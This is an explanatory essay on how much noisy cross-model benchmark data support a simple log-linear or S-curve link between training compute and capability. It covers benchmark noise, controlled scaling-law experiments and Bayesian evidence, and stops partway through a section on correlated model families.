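# How much evidence noisy data across AI models gives for a simple link between compute and capability

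## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a neural network trained on text. Developers have trained many of them, using very different amounts of computation. People who forecast artificial intelligence often plot these models on one chart, with a dot for each model. The horizontal axis shows the amount of arithmetic used in training, on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step to the right means ten times as much. The vertical axis shows the score on some test. With a hundred or so models, the dots form a wide cloud that rises from lower left to upper right. At any given amount of computation, some models score far above others. The forecaster fits a line or gentle curve to the dots and extends it to predict the scores of models that nobody has built yet.

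Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes a chart of this sort for GPQA Diamond, which has 198 hard science questions with four possible answers each. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, estimates that accuracy rises by around 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute once models pass 10²⁴ operations. Yet DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen1.5 72B, two models from the first half of 2024 that each took about 10²⁴ operations to train, score 42% and 29% in Epoch AI's table. That 13-point gap is larger than the gain the trend predicts from a tenfold increase in compute. People disagree about whether data this scattered justify the curve drawn through them, and about how much confidence a forecast from the curve deserves.

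### What the two axes measure

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For an ordinary "dense" language model, analysts approximate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D the number of tokens (the fragments of words into which the developer cuts the text). Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, explains the six. Running the network forward costs about two operations per parameter for each token, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. Llama 2-70B, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, comes to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only part of its network for each token, and then only the active parameters count: for DeepSeek-V2,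 21 billion of them and 8.1 trillion tokens give about 1.0 × 10²⁴.

The values on the vertical axis usually come from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark tasks, such as answering chemistry questions, are called *downstream tasks* because they differ from the training objective, which is to reduce the model's error in predicting the next token (its prediction loss). A *capability score* is any number that represents how well a model performs, whether its accuracy on one benchmark, an average over several, or a composite index.

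A *model family* consists of models of different sizes that one developer trains with nearly the same recipe, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. A *cross-model dataset* contains scores, collected without running an experiment, for models that different developers built with different data and methods. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) assembled 77 openly available models from 21 families. Within a family, a composite score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. The families lay on different lines because they differed in *compute efficiency*, which is how much capability a developer's recipe gets from a given amount of training compute.

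### The log-linear model and the S-curve

The simple hypothesis that forecasters fit to such data is the *log-linear model*:

score = a + b × log₁₀(C) + error

The slope b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. The constant a sets the height of the line, and the error term covers everything that moves a model off it. Controlled training runs, in which a developer changes little besides scale, give some reason to expect a form this simple. Most of the definitions below use an invented example. Suppose a hundred models have taken a test with four options per question, and the best-fitting line is score = −166 + 9 × log₁₀(C). The expected score is then 50% for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and 59% for one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

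A straight line cannot be right everywhere for a score of this kind. Guessing already earns 25%, and nobody can score above 100%, but the invented line drops below 25% at about 10²¹ FLOP and passes 100% before 10³⁰. Analysts therefore often bend the line into an S. They first correct the score for guessing, p = (score − chance) / (1 − chance), so that a raw 62.5% on a four-option test becomes 50%. They then take the *logit*, or log-odds, of p and fit the straight line to that:

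ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log₁₀(C) + error

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) fitted this form to the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 language models, adding terms for release period and developer. MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated b at 0.79, which means that a tenfold increase in compute takes a corrected score from 10% to 20%, from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%. The gains differ because the same step on the logit scale changes the score more near 50% than near 0% or 100%.

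*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which concerns a later stage of training, also uses an S-curve instead of a power law because the fits were more stable. Its curve has one more free number, the level at which performance flattens out. Forecasters need to be careful about whether they fix that level in advance, because a curve that must end at 100% and one that may end at 70% can look alike over the lower half of the data.

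### Correlation, intervals and Bayesian terms

In the invented example, the logarithms of compute have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of one tenfold step around 10²⁴, and the scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 12 points. The *correlation* r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the dots follow a straight line, is then 0.6. *R²* is the share of the variation in scores that the fitted model accounts for. With one predictor and a straight line, it equals the square of r, here 0.36. Knowing a model's compute would then reduce a forecaster's typical error only to 12 points, from the 15 points expected from guessing the average.

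A *confidence interval* is a range for an estimated quantity, calculated by a method that captures the true value at a stated rate. The slope of 9 points has a standard error of about 1.2, so the usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, runs from 6.6 to 11.4. The average score of models at 10²⁴ FLOP has an interval of similar width, from about 48% to 52%.

A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain the score of one new model, so it must also account for the scatter around the line. For a new model at 10²⁴ FLOP, it runs from about 26% to 74%. Increasing the sample from 100 models to 400 would halve the width of the confidence interval but barely narrow the prediction interval. A chart that shades only the confidence interval can therefore make readers far too sure of the next model's score.

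Bayesian terms describe how data should change belief. A *prior* is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the data, and a *posterior* is the probability afterwards. The *Bayes factor* is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose an analyst gives the log-linear model a prior of 20% and a more complicated rival 80%, so the odds are 1 to 4. If the observed scores have a probability of 0.06 under the log-linear model and 0.005 under the rival, the Bayes factor is 12. Multiplying the odds by 12 gives 12 to 4, so the posterior for the log-linear model is 75%. If a hypothesis doesn't fix the slope, the probability of the data depends on the slope, so the analyst averages that probability over all the slopes the hypothesis allows, weighted by their priors. If 95% of the posterior probability for b lies between 6.5 and 11.5 points,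 that range is a 95% *credible interval* for b.

### Existence, form and prediction

Arguments about these charts can easily confuse three questions that may have different answers: whether compute and capability are related at all, whether the simple form (a straight line or a plain S-curve) is the right one, and how well the fitted curve predicts a new model's score. In the invented example, the slope is more than seven standard errors from zero, so there is little doubt that a relationship exists. But the prediction interval is 48 points wide, which makes it of little use for predicting the next model's score.

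The 809 real models show much the same contrast. Mertens and colleagues estimate a slope of 0.79 with a standard error of 0.19, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.4 to 1.2. This excludes zero, which is evidence that a link exists. The standard error is complicated by how closely related many of the models are, since 770 of the entries drawn from a public leaderboard are built on only 211 base models. If all the variants of a base model scored alike, those 770 entries would carry only as much information as 211 independent ones, and 211 would be their *effective sample size*. The regression accounts for some of this by treating models from the same developer as related when it computes the standard error.

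Compute predicts scores poorly. It accounts for 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% remains unexplained after the regression also uses release period and developer. Among the ten main developers, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th percentile, even compared with others from the same developer and period. This spread means that where the regression predicts a score of 50%, the middle 80% of models would score between about 35% and 65%. A forecaster would need to know how efficient the developer usually is to get a range that narrow.

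The evidence on the form of the link is less clear. Mertens and colleagues got very similar results when they replaced the symmetric S-curve with two lopsided ones. This supports their conclusions, but it also means that the data give little basis for choosing between the curves. When they split 122 models from major developers at the median compute, the slope was 1.10 in the smaller half and 0.47 in the larger, whereas a single S-curve implies one slope for both. Each half has 61 models from a handful of developers, so the difference is probably no more than a warning sign, but a forecaster who extends the curve to higher compute would need to know which slope to use.

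The most direct check on prediction is a *back-test*, in which the analyst fits the curve only to earlier or smaller models and scores its predictions for later or larger ones. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) did this with 36 model sizes from 11 architectures and found an average error of 6 percentage points when predicting overall benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute. The error depends on the score being predicted as well as the method, since overall scores were easier to predict than scores on single tasks.

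### Where the scatter comes from

Some of the scatter arises because a benchmark has a limited number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. For n independent questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of an accuracy p is then √(p(1 − p)/n). Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that the standard error at 50% accuracy is 4 points on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. Two models must then differ by about 11 points for the gap in their overall accuracy to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing their results problem by problem can detect smaller differences. The standard error is larger when questions are related. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three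 times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Models also give different answers when asked the same question twice, and evaluators can reduce this noise by averaging over repeated runs.

Prompts and test settings add more noise. Epoch AI ran one of OpenAI's open models on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and sampling settings and got averages from 74% to 80%, a spread that could be due to chance on a test of 198 questions. The effect is larger when the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, changing the scaffold (the program that runs the model and gives it tools) moved GPT-5's result by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Anthropic found that as many as 6% of tasks in its runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.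 A dataset that takes some scores from developers and others from independent testers mixes all these conditions. For example, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for its Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, whereas Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs.

The compute figures on the horizontal axis also contain errors. Many developers do not publish parameter or token counts, and Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by how far off they may be, with 90% ranges of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. If scores rise 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a tenfold error in the estimate puts a model 12 points off the trend. Random errors of this kind also make the fitted slope too shallow, because they spread the data points horizontally but not vertically. Where nothing else is known about a model, Epoch AI may infer its compute from its benchmark scores. It warns analysts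 to exclude those figures from any study of compute and benchmarks, because using them would be circular.

All of this is measurement noise, which more questions, uniform test conditions and better records would reduce. Differences between training recipes also produce scatter, but perfect measurement would not remove it, because these differences are real causes of capability that the log-linear model leaves out. For example, DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen1.5 72B used similar compute but scored 13 points apart. With 198 questions, that gap has a standard error of about 5 points from the choice of questions, so luck with the test is unlikely to explain all of it, although the pair stands out partly because its gap is wide. DeepSeek's model used fewer active parameters and was trained on nearly three times as much text. Data quality, architecture and fine-tuning after the main training run can also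 separate models that used similar compute.

Left-out causes can also change the slope. The plain log-linear model gives every developer the same a and b, an assumption that *Sloth* (2024) identifies in earlier work on pooled data. But developers improved their methods over the same years that they increased their compute, and Denain notes that newer models outperform older ones trained with the same amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) concludes that a slope fitted to all models pooled is likely to be steeper than one fitted to models that share a training recipe, because it includes part of the gain from better algorithms. A forecaster who uses the pooled slope therefore assumes that algorithms will keep improving alongside compute as they did before.

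## Controlled training runs and the theory behind the simple curve

In controlled training runs, researchers vary only the size of the network and the amount of text, which separates the effect of compute from the other changes that came with it. In most of these runs, they measure prediction loss, the average of −ln(p) over many tokens, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69.

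### How loss falls with compute

The most widely used formula for loss is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model becomes, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β the extra loss from having too little text. Both terms are *power laws*: multiplying N by ten always divides A/N^α by the same number, 10^α. Researchers estimate the five constants E, A, B, α and β from their training runs.

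Compute enters through C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed budget, a larger model leaves less text to train on, since D = C/(6N), and the developer wants the N that makes the loss smallest. Substituting for D and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Together with the budget, this means that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both terms then shrink at the same rate:

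L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The reducible loss, L − E, is therefore a power law in compute, so it plots as a straight line on log-log axes. If α and β are both 0.3, the exponent on compute is 0.15, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the remaining reducible loss.

Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that the loss of language models falls predictably with scale over many orders of magnitude. They concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than data, and several early language models had too little training text as a result. Hoffmann and colleagues, who popularised the formula above in 2022 with their Chinchilla model, also ran controlled experiments but found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate (other researchers have since disputed the error bars of their fit). According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), later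 work traced the two groups' disagreement to choices such as how to count parameters and how long to warm up the learning rate, which matter most in small models.

Lourie and colleagues also tested how much tuning is needed to see a power law. They fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied the number of hyperparameter settings (choices such as the learning rate) that they tried at each size. No law was visible with 4 settings. It was clear but imprecise with 64, and the fit became accurate only with 256. Tuning matters because the power law describes the best model that a recipe can produce at each scale, and poorly tuned models lie above it. Even good fits became unreliable when extended to much larger models. Independent estimates, each based on 128 runs, agreed near the data but diverged far from it because they gave very different values of E.

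Compute alone doesn't determine the loss even within one recipe. Developers often train a small model on far more text than the optimum, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, assumed that α = β and rewrote the formula in terms of compute and the ratio M = D/N, the number of training tokens per parameter:

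L(C, M) = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η), with η = α/2

When reducible loss is plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, models with different values of M then lie on parallel lines. In these runs, about 20 tokens per parameter was close to optimal. Meta used 290 tokens per parameter for Llama 2 7B and about 1,900 for Llama 3 8B. If α were 0.3 and the optimum 20, the formula would imply that optimally proportioned models could match those losses with about 60% and 25% of the compute, respectively. Differences in M would therefore cause some scatter in a chart with only FLOP on its horizontal axis, even if every developer otherwise used the same recipe and every measurement were perfect.

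Gadre and colleagues tested the formula on 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models on three public collections of web text, using 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They then fitted the formula to five small models and used it to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. Training the larger model took more than 300 times as much compute as training the five small ones combined, and the prediction was within 0.7% of the measured loss.

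### Why a power law appears

A formula that fits small runs is easier to trust at larger scales if a known mechanism explains it. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) propose a geometric mechanism in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. An image or a passage of text is represented by thousands of numbers, but the features that matter for a task may vary in only d independent directions, forming a d-dimensional surface called a manifold. On their account, a network uses its parameters to divide this surface into small regions and approximate the right answer within each.

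If each region has side s, the number of regions needed to cover the surface is proportional to s^(−d), and so is N. With a straight-line approximation in each region, the error is proportional to s². The loss grows as the square of a small error, so it is proportional to s⁴. Replacing s with N^(−1/d) gives a reducible loss proportional to N^(−4/d), so α ≈ 4/d. This would also explain why the law holds over such a wide range. Halving s takes 2^d times as many parameters, so when d is large, model size can grow by many orders of magnitude while s shrinks only modestly.

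Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training small networks to imitate random networks whose number of inputs they controlled, and the measured dimension was almost exactly 4/α. The match was poorer for language models, whose exponent of about 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, while the measured dimension was at least 90. This doesn't contradict the theory, because 4/d is only a lower limit on α, and the network can exceed it if the data have helpful structure. But with d at 90 the limit is only 0.044, so the theory could not have predicted an exponent of 0.076.

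Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from skills instead of geometry. They suppose that a network either has or lacks each skill, and that it learns the most frequently useful skills first. Let the k-th most common skill be useful with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)). After a network has learned the first n skills, its reducible loss comes from the skills it still lacks, whose total frequency is proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α). If a network needs a fixed number of examples of each skill to learn it, n grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), where D is the amount of data, and the exponent for data is α/(α+1). The model therefore predicts that if the exponent for parameters is 0.4, the one for data should be about 0.29.

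To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks with these frequencies. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, at its own scale, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. In real language models, however, loss on most tokens improved at several scales instead of one. Six of the seven Pythia models they studied followed a power law with exponent 0.083, but the largest did not.

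Neither theory predicts the slope on its own, because Sharma and Kaplan need a measured dimension, and Michaud and colleagues derive their slope from an assumed power law in skill frequencies. The slope also depends on how the network learns. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) starts from the same frequencies and derives different exponents for loss against training steps. In Michaud and colleagues' notation, the exponent is α/(α+1) if rarer skills take proportionally longer to learn, and α if the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the steps.

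In both theories the exponent depends on the data, so there is no particular reason to expect the same exponent from developers who train on different text. Sharma and Kaplan also list reasons a power law could end, such as a limited dataset or data with extra, very thin dimensions that only huge networks can resolve. Both theories concern average loss, and if Michaud and colleagues are right, individual abilities may appear suddenly while that average improves smoothly. This would make scores on single tests harder to predict than loss.

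### From loss to test scores

Gadre and colleagues added a second formula that converts loss into the average error rate on a set of tests:

Err(L) = ε − k × exp(−γL)

They fitted ε, k and γ to six models, then used the two formulas in sequence to predict loss from compute and error from loss. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took 20 times as much compute as the six, the predicted average error over 17 tasks was off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of its value, depending on the training text. The 0.05% figure was probably partly luck, since leaving one of the six models out of the fit raised it to 10.64%. The 17 tasks were also favourable, because the team kept only those on which a small model already scored at least 10 points above chance.

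Single tasks were much harder to predict. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage, the predicted error rate was off by 26%, 80% and 82% of its value with the three training sets. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues offer an explanation, based on following individual questions through the steps that turn a model's output into a mark. An evaluator takes the probability the model gives the correct answer, rescales it so that the listed options add up to 100%, and marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the probability before rescaling had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. After rescaling, only about 40% of questions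 had a correlation that high, and the right-or-wrong marks were even less correlated with compute.

A formula for loss describes how the probability of the correct answer grows with scale, but whether a model gets a multiple-choice question right also depends on how it divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. A model that puts 40% on the correct option out of four is right if the other three have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on wrong ones could vary by many orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions and tasks should cancel part of this variation, which fits the contrast that Gadre and colleagues found.

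In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to predict performance on individual tasks from a "ladder" of 16 small models. They used four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and trained each size on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues' work suggests. The targets were two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. The whole ladder used less than 1% of the targets' compute, and the larger target used about 200 times as much as the largest model in the ladder.

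For each task, the team first applied the formula L(N, D) to the loss on the correct answers alone, then converted this task loss into accuracy with an S-curve. The predicted accuracy was off by an average of 3.8 percentage points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger, but the error varied greatly between tasks. The table shows each error as a share of the true accuracy, alongside how much the task loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints (saved copies) of the largest ladder model.

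| Task | Error, 7B target | Error, 13B target | Fluctuation in task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.19% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.26% |
| HellaSwag | 1.4% | 2.5% | 0.09% |
| Social IQa | 2.0% | 2.7% | 0.23% |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.2% | 4.7% | 0.56% |
| ARC-Easy | 9.4% | 11.4% | 0.66% |
| OpenBookQA | 10.6% | 7.8% | 0.34% |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.9% | 17.5% | 0.40% |

HellaSwag is among the best-predicted tasks here, although the method of Gadre and colleagues failed on it, so a task's predictability depends partly on the method. The errors on the two ARC tests look systematic, since the predictions were too low for both targets. When Bhagia and colleagues skipped the middle step and predicted accuracy directly from N and D, the average error exceeded 30 points. This is a reason for concern about fitting scores directly to scale, although they also extrapolated much further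 than most forecasters do with public scores.

Using compute alone in place of N and D worsened the fit to the ladder's small models on every task, but it didn't always worsen the predictions for larger models. For the 7B target, the error in predicted task loss rose from 1.3% to 4.3% on MMLU but fell from 13.3% to 5.3% on ARC-Easy.

The results also cover only one question format, in which Bhagia and colleagues compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. In the other common format, the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter. This skill appears only in models with several billion parameters, so the ladder models were too small to give much information about it.

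If accuracy, corrected for guessing, is an S-curve in loss, as in the two-step method, then its logit is a straight line in loss. The plain S-curve assumes that the logit is also a straight line in the logarithm of compute. That would hold if each tenfold increase in compute lowered loss by the same amount, but under a power law the reductions shrink. With an exponent of 0.15, three successive tenfold increases remove 29%, 21% and 15% of the original reducible loss. The logit should therefore rise more slowly at higher compute, even within one recipe. The lower slope that Mertens and colleagues found in the upper half of their compute range is consistent with this, though their models also differ in many other ways.

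In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models, including those left out of the 17-task average. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend. Some of these patterns depended on the set-up. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in these data but followed a clean curve in another team's controlled runs. In that team's data, BoolQ appeared to have no trend only because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. The 39% therefore applies only to one group of fairly small models, and some of the failures may disappear with larger models or better tests. Forecasters still need to check that each test has a smooth trend before extending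 it.

### Noise in the benchmark

Part of the prediction error comes from the test itself. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measure two properties of a benchmark:

noise = standard deviation of a model's scores over its last n checkpoints / their mean

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models trained with similar compute

Small models' scores were better at predicting which of two training datasets would produce the better large model when the benchmark had a high signal-to-noise ratio. Across benchmarks, the correlation between this ratio and how often small and large models ranked pairs of datasets in the same order was 0.79.

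Noise alone partly predicted how far a fitted curve's predictions would miss. Heineman and colleagues used Bhagia and colleagues' small models to predict the scores of OLMo 2 13B on 30 tasks, then compared the error on each task with the noise in its score over that model's last 30 checkpoints. The correlation was 0.653 (R² = 0.426), so noisier tasks tended to have larger errors, but more than half of the variation in error had other sources. Heineman and colleagues suggest that noise sets a floor on the error, because no curve can reliably predict a score to within less than the score's own fluctuations. An error well above that floor is probably due to the curve.

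Bhagia and colleagues reported a stronger correlation, 0.82, between fluctuation in task loss and the error in converting loss to accuracy for the 7B target. But they used only ten tasks, and the correlation falls to about 0.33 without one of them, Winogrande. The larger sample in *Signal and Noise* is better evidence, although it too involves a single target model.

This kind of noise is probably a minor cause of the scatter in cross-model charts. Heineman and colleagues found that the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on ARC-Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints, while models from different developers with similar compute can differ by more than 10 points on a test.

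### Which formula fits best

The standard formula has known faults. It implies an infinite loss when there is no training data, whereas a model that guesses evenly among V possible tokens has a loss of ln V. It also treats repeated text as if it were new, and cannot describe a large network that memorises a small dataset and gets worse on new data. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a replacement:

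L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

Here L₀ is the loss from guessing, T is the number of training examples including repeats, and D is the number of distinct examples. When h is small and no text repeats, the formula behaves much like the standard one.

Bryant and Liu compared their formula with five others on nine collections of training runs, including five published sets for language models. In each test they withheld either the runs with the most compute or those with the most data, fitted every formula to the rest and scored the predictions. Their formula had the lowest median error in 16 of 18 tests, and the next best formula's error was typically 1.5 times as large. They report that the wins are statistically significant, but they counted them over 200 random resamples of the same runs, scored on the same withheld data, so the low p-values are weak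 evidence that the formula would also win on a new collection.

Two papers by other teams favor different formulas and, like Bryant and Liu's paper, each favors the one it introduces. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula that links N and D instead of adding separate terms for each. On 112 withheld high-compute runs, its average error was 0.60%, about a quarter of the standard formula's. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) compares another formula with Bryant and Liu's by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each run from a fit to all the others. The new formula predicted more accurately on both collections of runs, and also on withheld runs with more compute.

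The best formula for loss is therefore unsettled even under controlled conditions. In ordinary language-model training, the practical differences between formulas can be small. On Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, the standard formula's predictions of the withheld high-compute losses were typically off by about 2%. Longer extrapolations are less accurate. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that a fit to models with 14 and 30 million parameters was off by about 5% on those models and 8% on models with 60 to 600 million. All these formulas describe loss that falls smoothly towards a floor as models and fresh data grow together. Cross-model scores scatter far more than controlled losses, so they are unlikely to distinguish between the formulas.

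### What carries over to other developers' models

Bryant and Liu state that a fit holds only for one kind of architecture, data source and training recipe, because changing any of these changes the constants. Some changes act like a multiplier on compute. If a better recipe makes each operation worth e operations under the old one, C becomes eC in the formula, and the curve moves sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing slope. For example, Sharma and Kaplan cite work by Kaplan and colleagues in which transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, improved at similar rates over a large range of sizes, with losses that differed by a constant factor. A common slope with separate intercepts would be a reasonable model for developers who differed only in this way.

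Different training data can change the exponent too, and the effect of a small change grows with compute. Suppose two recipes have the same reducible loss at 10²² FLOP, with exponents of 0.15 and 0.12. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the recipe with the lower exponent would have 23% higher reducible loss. A developer who was ahead at small scale could therefore fall behind as compute increases.

How loss converts to test scores also depends on the training data. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, models trained on repeated text and on paraphrases of it fell on a single curve of test performance against loss. Lourie and colleagues rely on this pattern in their 2026 experiments but warn that it does not hold when the training data change. Gadre and colleagues likewise limit their predictions to models trained on the same data. They did not study fine-tuning, which many models on public charts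 have undergone after their main training run.

These experiments give good reason to expect loss to fall smoothly, by diminishing amounts, when one developer scales up one recipe. They also give some reason to expect smooth gains on broad averages of tests, and less reason to expect them on any single test. But they don't show that different developers' models share an intercept or a slope, so the evidence for using a single a and b in the log-linear model must come from cross-model data.

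## What a weak correlation can and cannot show

Cross-model data usually show a much looser link between compute and scores than controlled runs do. Suppose compute and scores have a correlation of 0.3 across a hundred models. Compute then accounts for only 9% of the variation in scores, so it is a poor predictor of any one model's score. The correlation is still good evidence that a relationship exists, because if compute and scores were unrelated, one at least this strong would appear in only about 1 in 400 samples of a hundred models.

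### Evidence that a relationship exists

A Bayes factor can compare a sloping line with a flat one, which represents no relationship. The exact calculation averages over every slope that the first hypothesis allows, but Raftery (1995), in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research*, gives a shortcut that needs only the correlation and the number of models. It comes from the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a hypothesis for fitting the data and penalises it for each number it has to estimate from them. For a linear regression with normally distributed errors,

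BIC′ = n × ln(1 − R²) + p × ln(n)

where n is the number of observations and p the number of predictors. The Bayes factor in favour of the regression is about exp(−BIC′/2). With compute as the only predictor, this becomes

Bayes factor ≈ (1 − r²)^(−n/2) / √n

The first part is how many times more probable the data are under the best-fitting slope than under a flat line. It can't fall below 1, because the analyst picks the slope after seeing the scores. Dividing by √n allows for that advantage. For the hundred invented models, 0.91^(−50) is about 112, and dividing by 10 gives a Bayes factor of 11. The table applies the shortcut to other invented datasets. Its last column shows how much knowing each model's compute shrinks the spread of prediction errors.

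| Correlation | Bayes factor, 20 models | Bayes factor, 100 models | Bayes factor, 1,000 models | Reduction in spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 11 | 10¹⁹ | 4.6% |
| 0.6 | 19 | 5 × 10⁸ | 10⁹⁵ | 20% |

A correlation of 0.3 slightly favours the flat line with 20 models but leaves no reasonable doubt about the slope with 1,000, because each additional model multiplies the first part of the formula by about 1.05. Raftery calls a Bayes factor between 3 and 20 "positive" evidence, one between 20 and 150 "strong", and anything higher "very strong". On this scale, the hundred models provide positive evidence, enough to move someone from even odds to a probability of about 92% that there is a slope.

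For a correlation of 0.1, the Bayes factor falls as the number of models grows from 20 to 100, and rises later. A large slope would probably have shown up in 100 models, so finding almost none is evidence for a flat line. With 1,000 models, a slope this small begins to be distinguishable from chance.

With 100 or more models, the shortcut is stricter than the usual significance test, which counts a slope as significant at the 5% level if it is at least about 2 standard errors from zero. Raftery calculates that the slope must be 2.15 standard errors from zero for 100 observations to give any evidence for a relationship, and 2.63 for 1,000 observations. Below about 50 observations, the shortcut is more lenient than the significance test. With 30, a slope 1.84 standard errors from zero is enough.

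The approximation works best when the prior contains about as much information as a single observation, and a different prior would give a different Bayes factor. Raftery found the approximation quite accurate in examples with as few as about 40 observations, so the figures for 20 models are rougher than the rest.

Even an enormous Bayes factor supports the straight line only relative to the flat one, and Raftery warns that all the statistical models being compared may be bad. For example, 1,000 AI models spread evenly over a range of log compute might have an average score that is flat up to the midpoint, jumps once, and then stays flat. If the jump accounts for 12% of the variation in scores, a straight line fitted to the same data has a correlation of 0.3. The Bayes factor for the line over "no relationship" would still be 10¹⁹, although the line has the wrong shape and would wrongly predict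 further gains from more compute.

### What the same correlation adds to a forecast

Suppose the hundred models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the base-10 logarithms of their compute have a standard deviation of 1. With a correlation of 0.3, the fitted line rises 4.5 points per tenfold increase in compute. The standard deviation of the scores around that line is √(1 − r²) times the original 15 points, or 0.954 × 15 = 14.3 points. Knowing a new model's compute therefore narrows the 95% prediction interval for its score from about 29 points on either side of the average to about 28 points on either side of the line.

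More data would hardly narrow the prediction interval. With 1,000 models, the Bayes factor would be 10¹⁹, but the interval would still be ±28 points. If compute and scores are both roughly normal, the model with more compute would have the higher score in only about 60% of randomly chosen pairs. Halving the spread of prediction errors would require a correlation of 0.87.

Weak correlations are more useful for predicting averages than individual scores. If a hundred new models used 10²⁴ FLOP each and another hundred used 10²⁵, the second group should score 4.5 points higher on average, with a standard error of about 2 points. That standard error assumes the 200 models are independent, which models on public charts often aren't.

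### Related models count as fewer

Models from one family share a recipe, so if one lies above the fitted line, its relatives probably do too. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give an approximation for how much this increases the variance of an estimated slope. Statisticians call the increase a design effect:

design effect ≈ 1 + (m − 1) × ρx × ρe

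Here m is the number of models per family, ρx is the correlation between the log compute of two models in the same family, and ρe is the correlation between their distances from the line. The effective sample size is the total number of models divided by the design effect.

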